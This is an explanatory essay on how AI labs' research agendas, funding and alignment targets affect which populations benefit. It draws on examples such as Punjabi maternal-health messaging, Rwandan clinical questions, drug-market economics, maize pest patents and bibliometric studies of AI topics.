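# How AI Labs' Choice of Research Problems Affects Who Benefits

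## From research choices to benefits: the steps in between

A research agenda is the set of problems to which a laboratory or a whole field devotes its people, money and computing power. The largest agendas in artificial intelligence (AI) belong to AI labs, the organisations that develop AI models, and above all to a few companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their best-known products are language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge collections of text.

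No lab can work on everything, so staff and computing time used for writing better software in English are not available for better medical answers in Punjabi. A lab's served population is the people for whose language, work, illnesses or market it builds and tests a system. Whether everyone else loses out is disputed, because a model that is good at one thing is often good at many others. Judging the dispute requires tracing a choice of research problem, step by step, to its effect on people's lives.

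### Who sets the agenda

In a company lab, executives set much of the agenda by rationing computing power. Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this, saying that long-term research takes most of the company's computing power and that hundreds of projects start from the bottom up. Both accounts may be partly right, since executives can deny computing power to a project that a researcher was free to propose. But the dispute is over chatbots versus other research, and has little bearing on which languages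 or illnesses OpenAI serves.

Spending and hiring also provide some evidence of AI companies' commercial priorities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, argues that spending on training a model tends to follow the model's commercial importance. For example, the Chinese company MiniMax used an estimated 40% of its training compute in 2025 on Hailuo 02, a video model, while the Hailuo line brought in about a third of revenue. The compute estimate is rough, and Epoch AI used the revenue figure to check it, so the similarity between the two is weak evidence for the general pattern. Job advertisements provide stronger evidence. Using the companies' careers pages, Epoch AI found that the share of open roles in selling and deploying products grew from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

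A company's legal form can require it to consider more people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose of serving the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The duty covers Punjabi speakers as part of humanity, but it doesn't determine whether the company should work on Punjabi before Polish.

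University researchers choose their own questions more freely. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes an agenda spread across thousands of people in hundreds of institutions, many of them pursuing their own curiosity without a committee's endorsement. But they lack computing power, and may depend on companies for it. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) observes that companies' credits and cloud allocations increasingly fill the gap as public science budgets shrink, while governments build public alternatives such as the European Union's EuroHPC programme.

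At a public funder, politicians set the budget and officials write the calls for proposals. Public money carries a mandate to raise the welfare of the general population, whereas private money in US health research leans towards commercial applications, as *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The mandate has limits, however. According to *The Industrialization of Research*, the US government designed Genesis, a programme for AI-driven science, while it was downgrading climate research. The general population also usually means the funder's own, which excludes most Punjabi speakers when the funder is in the US or the EU.

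### The chain, followed through one example

Punjabi has about 157 million native speakers, most of them in Pakistan and India. Suppose somebody wants a Punjabi health assistant that answers phone messages from pregnant women and new mothers and warns them when to go to hospital. The steps, in order, are funding, problem choice, data and benchmarks, capability, product and benefit, and Punjabi speakers can be left out at any of them.

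Funding comes first, and private investors look for customers who can pay. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares this with the drug industry, where investment can overlook lower-income groups. If nobody funds the assistant, there is no product to test, so nobody can record its failures.

Funding for health AI doesn't settle which problem developers will work on. A team could build a tool that reads hospital scans or a model that passes medical licensing exams in English, but neither would do much for a woman at home with a phone and a severe headache. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, list the decisions that developers make at this point: whom to build for, which tests to use, and what error rate to accept. Developers of a model that predicts tuberculosis, for instance, must decide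 whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Anthony and colleagues argue that people's social and cultural setting shapes how they answer such questions.

The assistant then needs text to learn from. Many labs train on the archive of web pages kept by Common Crawl, a non-profit. In Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), Punjabi accounts for 74 of every million pages in a recent crawl, while Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, accounts for 415. That makes Punjabi a low-resource language, one with little digital material for building AI, however many people speak it. Some languages have no figure because the detection software cannot recognise them.

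Labs also need benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models and guide their development. A benchmark can include Punjabi but miss how people write it. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to an Indian maternal-health charity. Of the 356 Punjabi messages in the sample, 227 were in Latin letters, a style that existing multilingual benchmarks barely cover.

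The choice of research problems affects what models can do. Khullar and colleagues had eight models sort messages in several languages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. On average, four of the best models wrongly classified 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script as having too little information, and 25.2% of those in Latin letters. For Punjabi, Latin letters lowered overall performance slightly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more with the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3. Much of the loss was easy to reverse. When another model converted the Latin-letter messages back into native script, Qwen3's score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 70.5 to 78.0 out of 100, close to the 78.2 for messages originally in native script. Researchers had to collect real messages to find out that the models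 could mostly do the medical sorting and that the spelling was the obstacle.

Turning a capable model into a service takes further work. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, built an assistant for India on GPT-4 Turbo, a general model from OpenAI. They had to add a library of Indian maternal care guidelines, a filter that answers messages about dangerous symptoms with replies written by experts, and tests developed jointly with clinicians. On 150 labelled messages, the filter caught 86.7% of emergencies. Their partners have since begun a pilot. The platform serves users in English, Hindi and Assamese, so a Punjabi speaker can't use it in her own language, even if the underlying model could handle it.

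Launch decisions can exclude people too. In July 2026, OpenAI began releasing a dedicated health feature to adults in the United States, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), although hundreds of millions of people already ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions every week. People in wealthy countries can also be excluded. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* explains that an earlier waiting list was closed to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

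Even a correct reply helps a woman only if she reads it, believes it and can act on it. For some of the users Jha and colleagues describe, travel time, cost and a shortage of qualified staff make it hard to get care even after good advice.

### Steering or spillover

There are two competing hypotheses about who benefits. Under the steering hypothesis, research agendas direct benefits towards the populations they serve, while losses at each step from research to benefits accumulate for everyone else. Under the spillover hypothesis, general-purpose models benefit people widely whatever the agenda, because a capability developed for one population also works for others.

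Supporters of steering can point to tools that didn't work outside the places they were built for. Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, but the existing systems had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, as Anthony and colleagues recount. The government and research scientists had to label images of local roads and train a new system from scratch. Development effort in language technology is also only loosely related to the number of people it could reach. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Their fitted curve implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many as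 Igbo, with 31 million. They add that a listed model may not work well. Having few models also doesn't prove that Igbo speakers are badly served, since one large model might handle Igbo without any special effort.

The spillover case rests mainly on that possibility, and the best evidence for it comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers. Experts then rated how five language models and local doctors and nurses answered a sample of these questions. Every model scored higher than the clinicians. When the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda, one model, Meditron, produced nothing usable, but the other four lost only 0.15 points on a five-point scale and still outscored the clinicians.

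*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark with expert-checked translations in nine languages, suggests that spillover depends on which model people can get. Five closed models, whose makers do not release them for download, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more text. The drop was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download, and 13.6 to 20.8 points for three models specialised in medicine. The closed models' gaps may be small because skill learned in English carries over by itself, or because the companies deliberately trained on Swahili and Zulu, which would be a change of agenda.

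The disagreement comes partly from different comparisons. Believers in spillover usually compare a world with AI to a world without it, while believers in steering compare the actual research agenda with one that put other people first. Rwandan health workers could gain a great deal on the first comparison and still be badly served on the second. Deciding between the hypotheses would take evidence on how much a population gains from work aimed at it, beyond what general models already provide.

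### Absence, performance and benefit

Arguments on both sides often slide between being absent from the data, getting worse performance and getting less benefit. These can come apart.

Punjabi's share of the web, 74 pages in a million, affects what goes into a model but is a poor guide to how the model will behave. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, most models did about as well on Indian languages in native script as on English. Accuracy still fell when Hindi was written in Latin letters, even though Hindi has far more text than Punjabi.

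The benefit of a tool is the difference it makes to a person compared with what they would otherwise have had, which a performance score on a task does not measure. In a study in Rwanda by Rutunda and colleagues, Google's Gemini-2 outscored local general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, several times the 0.15 points that the models lost by working in Kinyarwanda. But the doctors were imitating an advice line that did not exist, and a village health worker's real alternative may be no answer at all. People who get somewhat worse performance can therefore gain more from it than well-served patients elsewhere. The study measured only the quality of single answers, and it left to field studies whether health workers would follow the advice and whether patients would recover sooner.

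### How a model learns what counts as a good answer

Any score for performance presupposes a standard of good answers, and labs train such a standard into the model itself.

A model is first trained to predict text. It repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and after each guess an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of medicine this way because they help it guess well. Languages with little text get few of these adjustments. They also tend to split into more tokens. Answers in the Rwandan study averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, which raised the cost of an answer from $0.0035 in English to $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda.

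A model trained only this way continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so labs train it further towards a chosen standard of behaviour, the alignment target. One method uses ratings from annotators, people the lab pays or recruits to rate or write responses. The lab shows them two or more answers to the same question and records which they judge better. These records are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from them to score new answers as the annotators would, and the lab then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ratings can come from specialists. Times of AI reported that physicians gave feedback on more than 600,000 outputs for OpenAI's health feature.

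The other route starts from written rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. Many labs combine the two routes, so an alignment target may consist of rules, ratings or both.

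The people who write the rules or rate the answers decide what a good answer is, and outsiders can easily miss what matters locally. For example, the Indian maternity assistant must not speculate about the sex of a fetus, but an annotator in another country might well have rated a playful guess as friendly. Even the project's own medical experts did not recognize many of its criteria at first, and identified them only as they discussed early versions of the system.

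No single method follows a research choice all the way to a patient. The kinds of evidence differ in which steps they can observe:

| Kind of evidence | Step it can observe | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory, with tests in medicine and farming | Funding and problem choice | Whether AI follows the same pattern |
| Bibliometric studies (statistics on publications) | Funding and problem choice | Unpublished work inside companies |
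| Benchmark analyses | Benchmarks | How far labs build towards each test |
| Audits of language and health data | Data, and sometimes capability | Use and its effects |
| Usage records and user surveys | Product | Whether use helps |
| Field trials | Benefit | Places and tools without a trial |
| Studies of preference data and model answers | The alignment target, within capability | Whether a better match improves lives |

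## Economic theory and its tests in medicine and farming

Economists use the theory of directed technical change to explain why research agendas favour some populations. Innovators choose which technologies to improve by comparing expected revenue with cost, so the direction of progress depends partly on who can pay. They enter a field when expected revenue exceeds the fixed cost, which they pay once regardless of how many customers they gain. For an AI product in a new language, the fixed cost includes collecting text and speech, building tests and hiring local experts.

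For a product aimed at the speakers of one language, the calculation is:

profit = speakers × adoption × revenue per user − fixed cost

Adoption is the share of speakers who use the product. The table applies the formula to two languages, with invented figures.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 10 million | 80 million |
| Adoption | 30% | 5% |
| Users | 3 million | 4 million |
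| Revenue per user | $60 | $2 |
| Total revenue | $180 million | $8 million |
| Profit if the fixed cost is $20 million | $160 million | −$12 million |
| Profit if the fixed cost is $5 million | $175 million | $3 million |

At a fixed cost of $20 million, a company serves only language A. Language B would have more users, but each would bring in only $2, a thirtieth as much as a user in language A. To break even on language B, the company would need to earn $5 per user or raise adoption to 12.5%. The formula doesn't measure how much the product helps people, so a language B user whose life it saves still counts as $2.

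At a fixed cost of $5 million, the company serves both languages. Costs could fall that far because the technology gets cheaper or because the languages share a model. If $15 million of the original $20 million pays for general abilities such as reasoning, and the company has already spent it to win customers in language A, then revenue from language B has to cover only the remaining $5 million. This is the spillover hypothesis in terms of cost, where one population's spending pays for most of what another population needs.

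A company that serves both languages may still serve one better. Suppose a further improvement costs $1 million and would raise revenue by a tenth in either language. It would bring in $18 million from language A and $0.8 million from language B, so the company makes it only for A. With limited staff and computing power, the company will also do a project that earns $175 million before one that earns $3 million. Cheaper development leads the company to serve more languages, but the most profitable ones still come first.

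*Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (2024) makes this argument about AI. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It names economic value as one of the largest reasons why developers favour rich countries and major languages, and adds that government support for more inclusive work is inconsistent. This account of the incentives is plausible but hard to test, because a good product enlarges its own market. If English speakers spend more on AI, that spending could be the reason developers favour English, or it could be the result of AI already working better in English. Economists have found ways to separate these two explanations in medicine and farming.

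### New drugs and the baby boom

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, started from a model in which companies choose which group of patients to research drugs for. The rate at which new drugs appear for a group is

n = δ(λ − 1)γY − r,

or zero if that number is negative. Y is the group's total income, γ the share of income its members spend on the drug, and λ − 1 the markup over production cost. The interest rate, r, is what the company could have earned by putting its money elsewhere. The remaining term, δ, is how much innovation a dollar of research buys, which depends on how hard the science is. As in the language example, a group whose spending falls below a threshold gets no research at all, and income matters as well as headcount. The formula also allows for a rival explanation. If δ varies enormously between diseases, companies will mostly go where the science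 is easy, and market size will hardly matter.

To find out which explanation fits, the two economists needed markets that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to the quality of drugs, so they used the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the markets changed with the age and income of the US population over about 30 years. Markets for drugs used mainly by the young shrank, and markets for drugs used mainly by the middle-aged grew. Drug companies did not cause the baby boom, so if approvals followed these shifts, the market was probably driving the research.

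When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. For drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, the increase was 4–6%. The total, including generic copies, rose by 6%. Potential market size counts only changes in population and income, and in a second data source, a 1% rise in it went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. That would make innovation roughly proportional to sales, so the responses are more plausible than they look. Approvals of the most innovative drugs also rose with the market size expected five years later. Since 10 to 15 years typically pass between research and approval, companies seem to have anticipated demand 10 to 20 years ahead.

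A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, also found that larger markets attract more innovation, but the effect was much weaker. A 1% larger market drew well under 0.5% more innovation, and at the average market size, one more new drug required another $1.8 billion in revenue over the life of a patent. A disease with ten times the revenue would attract ten times as many new drugs if innovation were proportional to the market, but fewer than about three times as many at the later estimate. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the extra drugs may be less useful than the earlier ones, in which case counting drugs overstates how much patients in large markets gain.

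The baby boom study compares age groups within one rich country, but the differences between countries are starker. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden and receive less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). These figures alone don't explain the gap, since tropical diseases might also be scientifically harder, but the American evidence makes patients' inability to pay a credible part of the explanation.

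Outside incentives can make up for weak demand. The Orphan Drug Act gave companies incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases in the United States. Acemoglu and Linn review research that found that deaths among people with those diseases then declined relative to others. They also cite a study that found that companies started more clinical trials of vaccines after policy changes had made those vaccines more profitable.

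### Maize pests and the people research leaves out

The drug studies show that markets affect what gets invented, but not how much neglected people lose, since they might do nearly as well with technology built for somebody else. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) measures that loss in farming. Economists call a technology inappropriate when its developers have adapted it to conditions in rich countries and it works poorly elsewhere.

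For example, two maize pests, the European maize borer and the maize rootworm, are major threats in the United States and Western Europe, while a third, the maize stalk borer, is a major threat in much of sub-Saharan Africa. In Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* (2021), Moscona reported 5,334 biotechnology patents related to the first two pests and five related to the third. Acemoglu's slides, *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology* (2022), divide the larger figure into 5,007 patents for the European borer and 327 for the rootworm. The technology does not transfer easily because companies modify maize to produce toxins that work only against particular types of insect.

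Patent counts for a wider range of pests and disease-causing organisms follow the same pattern as those for the three insects. Inventors worldwide have taken out an average of 57.2 patents for each organism present in the United States, and 11.1 for each one absent from it. Among organisms found in only one of three countries, the averages are 42.1 for the United States, 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil.

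Patent counts don't measure harvests. African farmers might have low yields because of bad roads, expensive credit or poor government, in which case better seeds would make little difference. To rule this out, Moscona and Sastry compared different crops within the same country. They used a global compendium to list the pests and diseases in each country and the crops that each can attack. For every crop, they calculated how much a country's pests differ from those in the countries that develop the technology.

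Suppose a country's wheat has much the same pests as American wheat, but its maize has quite different ones. If improved varieties arrive for wheat but not for maize, and wheat does comparatively well, national failings can't explain the difference, because both crops grow under the same government and depend on the same banks. Across the world's crops, Moscona and Sastry found that the greater the mismatch in pests, the less technology farmers received from abroad and the less they produced. The result also held after they accounted for how well the land suited each crop.

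They used these estimates in an economic model and calculated that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the differences between countries in agricultural productivity. That is a large share for a single cause, though other causes explain most of the differences. The figure is less certain than the comparison between crops because it also depends on the model's assumptions.

India and parts of Brazil have pests fairly similar to those in the United States, so their farmers can benefit from American research, while farmers in large parts of sub-Saharan Africa cannot. Poverty alone therefore does not determine which farmers lose out. Research benefits other populations more when their conditions closely resemble those of the population it was for, so some choices of problem spread their benefits further than others. By the Harvard University essay's calculation, the least productive countries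 would gain most from technology designed for India and Nigeria, whose pests resemble those of many other neglected places.

### Labour-saving AI where workers are plentiful

Acemoglu has extended the argument from seeds to AI, where the relevant difference between countries is wages rather than insects. In a 2020 article for Project Syndicate, he wrote that a few companies in the United States and China shape the direction of AI, and that their business models favour automating tasks. Automation suits countries where workers are scarce and expensive. Most developing countries have plentiful labour and scarce capital, and companies in rich countries have no reason to develop technology for those conditions. By 2022 he was warning that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". Big data and constant product testing let companies tailor innovation more closely to their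 own customers than before, and the gap between rich and poor countries in postgraduate skills had widened.

The argument involves two harms. The first is that the technology is useless to poorer countries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system does a clerk's work for $10,000 a year. It saves money where a clerk earns $40,000 and wastes it where a clerk earns $3,000. The second is lost trade, because companies in a rich country that automate the work no longer need to buy it from a low-wage country. Rethink Priorities considers this a serious threat, because manufacturing for export has been the most reliable route out of poverty and AI also endangers the main alternative, services. Falling prices reduce the first harm but worsen the second. At $1,000 a year, the system is worth buying in both countries, but clerks in both may lose their jobs.

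The main reply is that Acemoglu focuses on the wrong scarcity. Poor countries have many workers but few specialists, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI supplies skills that are relatively scarce there. Software that replaces an expensive radiologist in Boston could provide the only reading of a scan in a rural clinic elsewhere, even if the lab never intended that use. General models answered the Rwandan health workers' questions better than local clinicians did, which fits this reply well.

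Evidence on jobs is more mixed. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. These findings count against the prediction that AI will hurt poor countries first, but those sectors might have grown anyway, and some of the harm through trade could take years to appear. Workers who rarely use AI are partly protected from it but also gain little from it. The Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels.

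Its other reply is that adapting an existing AI system costs far less than building one from scratch, so most developing countries can benefit without doing frontier research. In the language example, adaptation lowers the cost from $20 million to $5 million. But adaptation depends on somebody making a suitable model available, and the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

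Other economists doubt that the choice of technology is the main obstacle. In the University of Auckland's *Economists urge action to prevent ‘AI poverty traps’* (2025), Asha Sundaram and Dennis Wesselbaum point to a lack of digital infrastructure and skilled workers. If they are right, even an ideally suited system would reach few people, and changing the research agenda alone would achieve little. Project Syndicate's *Will Today’s Tech Wave Drown Developing Countries?* adds that no country can simply reject AI, even if it increases unemployment and inequality, so governments have to judge which technologies suit their economies.

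Acemoglu's more recent work also softens his 2020 warning that technological change would increasingly disfavour poor countries. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, model countries that adopt technology from the world's leaders. Inappropriate technology slows adoption and leaves a country poorer relative to the leaders. In the long run, the country still grows as fast as they do, because falling further behind gives it more to copy and lets it improve faster. In the model, a given degree of mismatch therefore causes a lasting income gap that doesn't widen forever, though the gap could still grow if AI made the mismatch worse.

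Both sides agree that AI could be useful in poor countries. Acemoglu suggests applying it to education, health care and advice for farmers. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, says AI can both shift income towards owners of capital and make workers more capable. The two sides disagree about whether companies will produce such useful AI without outside pressure. Acemoglu thinks they won't, and wants a "Green Revolution for AI", named after the mid-century effort to breed better crops for developing countries. Foundations paid for much of that work, but he credits developing countries with most of the intellectual leadership. The high-yielding rice IR8, for example, came from an institute in the Philippines.

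### How far the lessons carry over to AI

AI companies face much the same basic incentive as drug and seed companies, because they also have large fixed costs and need revenue to cover them. When AI is used to develop drugs, the drug market's incentives apply directly. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring commercially attractive diseases unless funders redirect it, because a cheaper search for molecules doesn't make malaria patients any more able to pay for drugs.

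The largest difference between AI and these fields is how much of the cost different populations can share. A blood pressure drug doesn't treat malaria, and a toxin that kills one species of borer may not kill another, but most of the models tested in Rwanda lost little quality when they worked in Kinyarwanda. Drugs have some spillovers too. Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, and Acemoglu and Linn showed that their theory holds even when such luck plays a large part in discovery. Companies can therefore still aim at rich markets when research has spillovers, but the spillovers reduce what everyone else loses.

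How much they reduce it probably varies by product. Arithmetic and general medical knowledge are much the same everywhere. Software that judges the state of a road, understands a regional accent or follows a country's treatment guidelines is more like a seed, because it depends on local facts that a developer must collect. The World Bank, though optimistic about adaptation, warns that AI is especially prone to such mismatches because its abilities come from its training data. The 15–20% figure from farming therefore can't serve as an estimate for AI in general. For products that depend most on local facts, the true figure might be as high or higher.

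Market size may also predict the direction of AI research less well than it predicts new drugs. In the drug model, companies favour problems where a dollar of research buys more progress, and in AI these may be the problems whose answers are easy to check. The choice of benchmarks, for example, depends more on ease of scoring than on economic value. AI companies can also respond to demand faster than drug companies, which have to bet on a market many years ahead. An AI company can add a language soon after paying customers appear, so neglect should be easier to reverse.

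The cost of serving each user puts poorer populations at a disadvantage. The language example left out this cost, which arises because every answer uses computing power. If serving a user costs $1 a year, language A's revenue after this cost falls from $180 million to $177 million, which hardly matters. Language B's falls from $8 million to $4 million, which no longer covers even the lower fixed cost of $5 million, so the company drops the language. Cheap adaptation is therefore not enough when users can pay very little. Running the model must also be cheap, or someone else must pay for it.

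A direct test for AI could borrow from either design. Researchers following the drug study would look for a population whose spending power changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and check whether labs then did more work on its language. The crop design may be easier to copy. Researchers could rank tasks within a single country by how closely they resemble the same tasks in the United States, and check whether AI helps less with tasks that differ more. Bad internet connections and weak institutions would affect all the tasks, much as bad roads affect both wheat and maize.

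## Bibliometric studies of what AI researchers work on

Publications are the fullest public record of what AI researchers work on. Bibliometric studies use them to count papers on each topic, trace funding and identify whose work other researchers build on. However, the record underrepresents company research, because companies spend most of the money in AI but universities write most of the papers.

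### Money, models and papers

In 2021, the US government provided $1.5 billion for non-defence AI and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. In drug research, companies have provided only about half of the funding in recent decades, and governments and non-profits have provided the rest. A disease that drug companies neglect may therefore still attract substantial public research, but public funders of AI have far less money to fill the gaps.

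The imbalance has persisted. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Neither figure measures research spending, because private investment also pays for data centres and sales staff, and government contracts include ordinary purchases. But if even a tenth of the 2025 investment went into research, that tenth would exceed the government's total for all twelve years.

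Companies produce most notable AI models but only a small share of AI papers. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia one. Academia accounts for 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, and industry for 11.5%. A study that weights every paper equally therefore mostly describes university research, even if a few companies decide what the most widely used models can do.

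Acknowledgements give some idea of who funds papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* analysed 49,811 papers presented at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% acknowledged money from a company, 51% acknowledged a public or non-profit funder, and the rest named no funder. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because researchers sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder, and a company's own employees may have no grant to acknowledge. Some papers from company labs are therefore probably counted among those with no named funder.

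### Topics in company and university papers

The best-known comparison of topics is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020). They started with 1.84 million articles on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, and picked out the AI papers up to August 2020. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, such as "clinical", "patients", "medical" and "healthcare". The researchers treated each group as a topic, discarded those too generic or obscure to be useful, and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each of the remaining 557.

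They measured the diversity of a collection of papers in three ways:

- Balance depends on how evenly the papers spread over the topics. One version is equivalent to the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics.
- Weitzman diversity depends on how far apart the topics are, regardless of how many papers each one has. Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper.
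- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. It is the average distance between two papers picked at random, or the sum of pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the topics' shares of the papers and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them.

The table applies these measures to three invented research groups, each with two topics.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Speech recognition and translation | Speech recognition and epidemics | Speech recognition and epidemics |
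| Split of papers | 50:50 | 50:50 | 90:10 |
| Distance between topics | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Balance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Weitzman diversity | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Group A has good balance but works on two closely related problems. Group C has the same Weitzman diversity as group B, although hardly anyone in it studies epidemics. A finding that holds on all three measures is therefore more convincing than one that holds on a single measure.

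The diversity of AI research as a whole rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, by the two measures that account for how many papers each topic has. Klinger and colleagues then compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. Because a larger collection tends to cover more topics, they drew random samples of 1,000 papers from each group and repeated the draw 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure.

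The difference was much less clear between individual organisations. Among 188 organisations that published heavily between 2018 and 2020, companies mostly had lower diversity than other institutions with similar output, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the least diverse organisations, as were Google and Microsoft. About 60% of papers with a company author also had a university author, so the two groups in the main comparison overlap. The difference between companies and universities may matter less than the difference between a well-funded mainstream, in companies and elite universities, and everyone else.

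Low diversity doesn't by itself harm anyone. A lab that worked only on translation would score poorly on diversity but could serve speakers of hundreds of languages. The subjects that companies favour are better evidence of who might benefit. Company papers were more likely than others to deal with advertising, product recommendations and the chips that run large models. Papers without a company author were more likely to deal with medical scans, patient care, epidemics, and law and ethics. That pattern broadly fits the economic prediction that companies follow revenue, although research on securing connected devices, which also has commercial uses, was more common in academic work.

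Later evidence also suggests that company-funded research is narrower, but the differences are small. In the study of conference papers, the ten most cited fields received 77% of the citations made by company-funded papers, 75% of those made by papers with other funding and 72% of those made by unfunded papers.

Health also appears to be a minor subject in company research on generative AI, which produces text or images. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. This area made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing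 them, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias, which includes errors that vary with a person's language, income or race.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas of risk in everyday use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Medicine appeared in 0.6% of company papers (9 of 1,527) and 1.5% of university papers (53 of 3,578), with credit for joint papers divided among the authors' institutions.

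These percentages are probably too low. The search for medical papers used only the terms "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could easily have missed a paper about diagnosing patients. Paper counts also understate the companies' influence, since their 9 medical papers had 1,239 citations and the universities' 53 had 880. Companies did study at least one practical risk, accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. It was the subject of 1.6% of their papers, twice the universities' share. The study provides reasonable evidence that large companies published little on medical uses, but none on which patients they intended to help. It also provides little evidence about research on health care in poorer countries, because all six universities are in the United States.

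### Research with a social purpose

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the reasons researchers gave for their work, rather than sorting papers by subject. They took the 100 most cited papers from two prestigious conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

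| How the paper treats societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| Names a need without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Explains the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explains the connection rigorously | 4% |

Only 15% of the papers made a real attempt to link the project to a need in society. One paper discussed how the work might do harm, and another mentioned the possibility. The merits they claimed were usually technical: performance in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice or respect for persons.

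Pairs of annotators independently read 40% of the papers and agreed well on how each one treated social needs and possible harms, so the counts are probably sound for these 100 papers. Birhane and colleagues' political reading is more debatable. They argue that the field defines merits such as performance and efficiency in ways that favour people who already have power. But their category of efficiency includes low cost and learning from fewer labelled examples, which matter most to populations with little money or data. A cheaper way to run a model could make it worthwhile to serve a language whose speakers bring in only $2 each, even if the researchers who invented the method never thought about those speakers.

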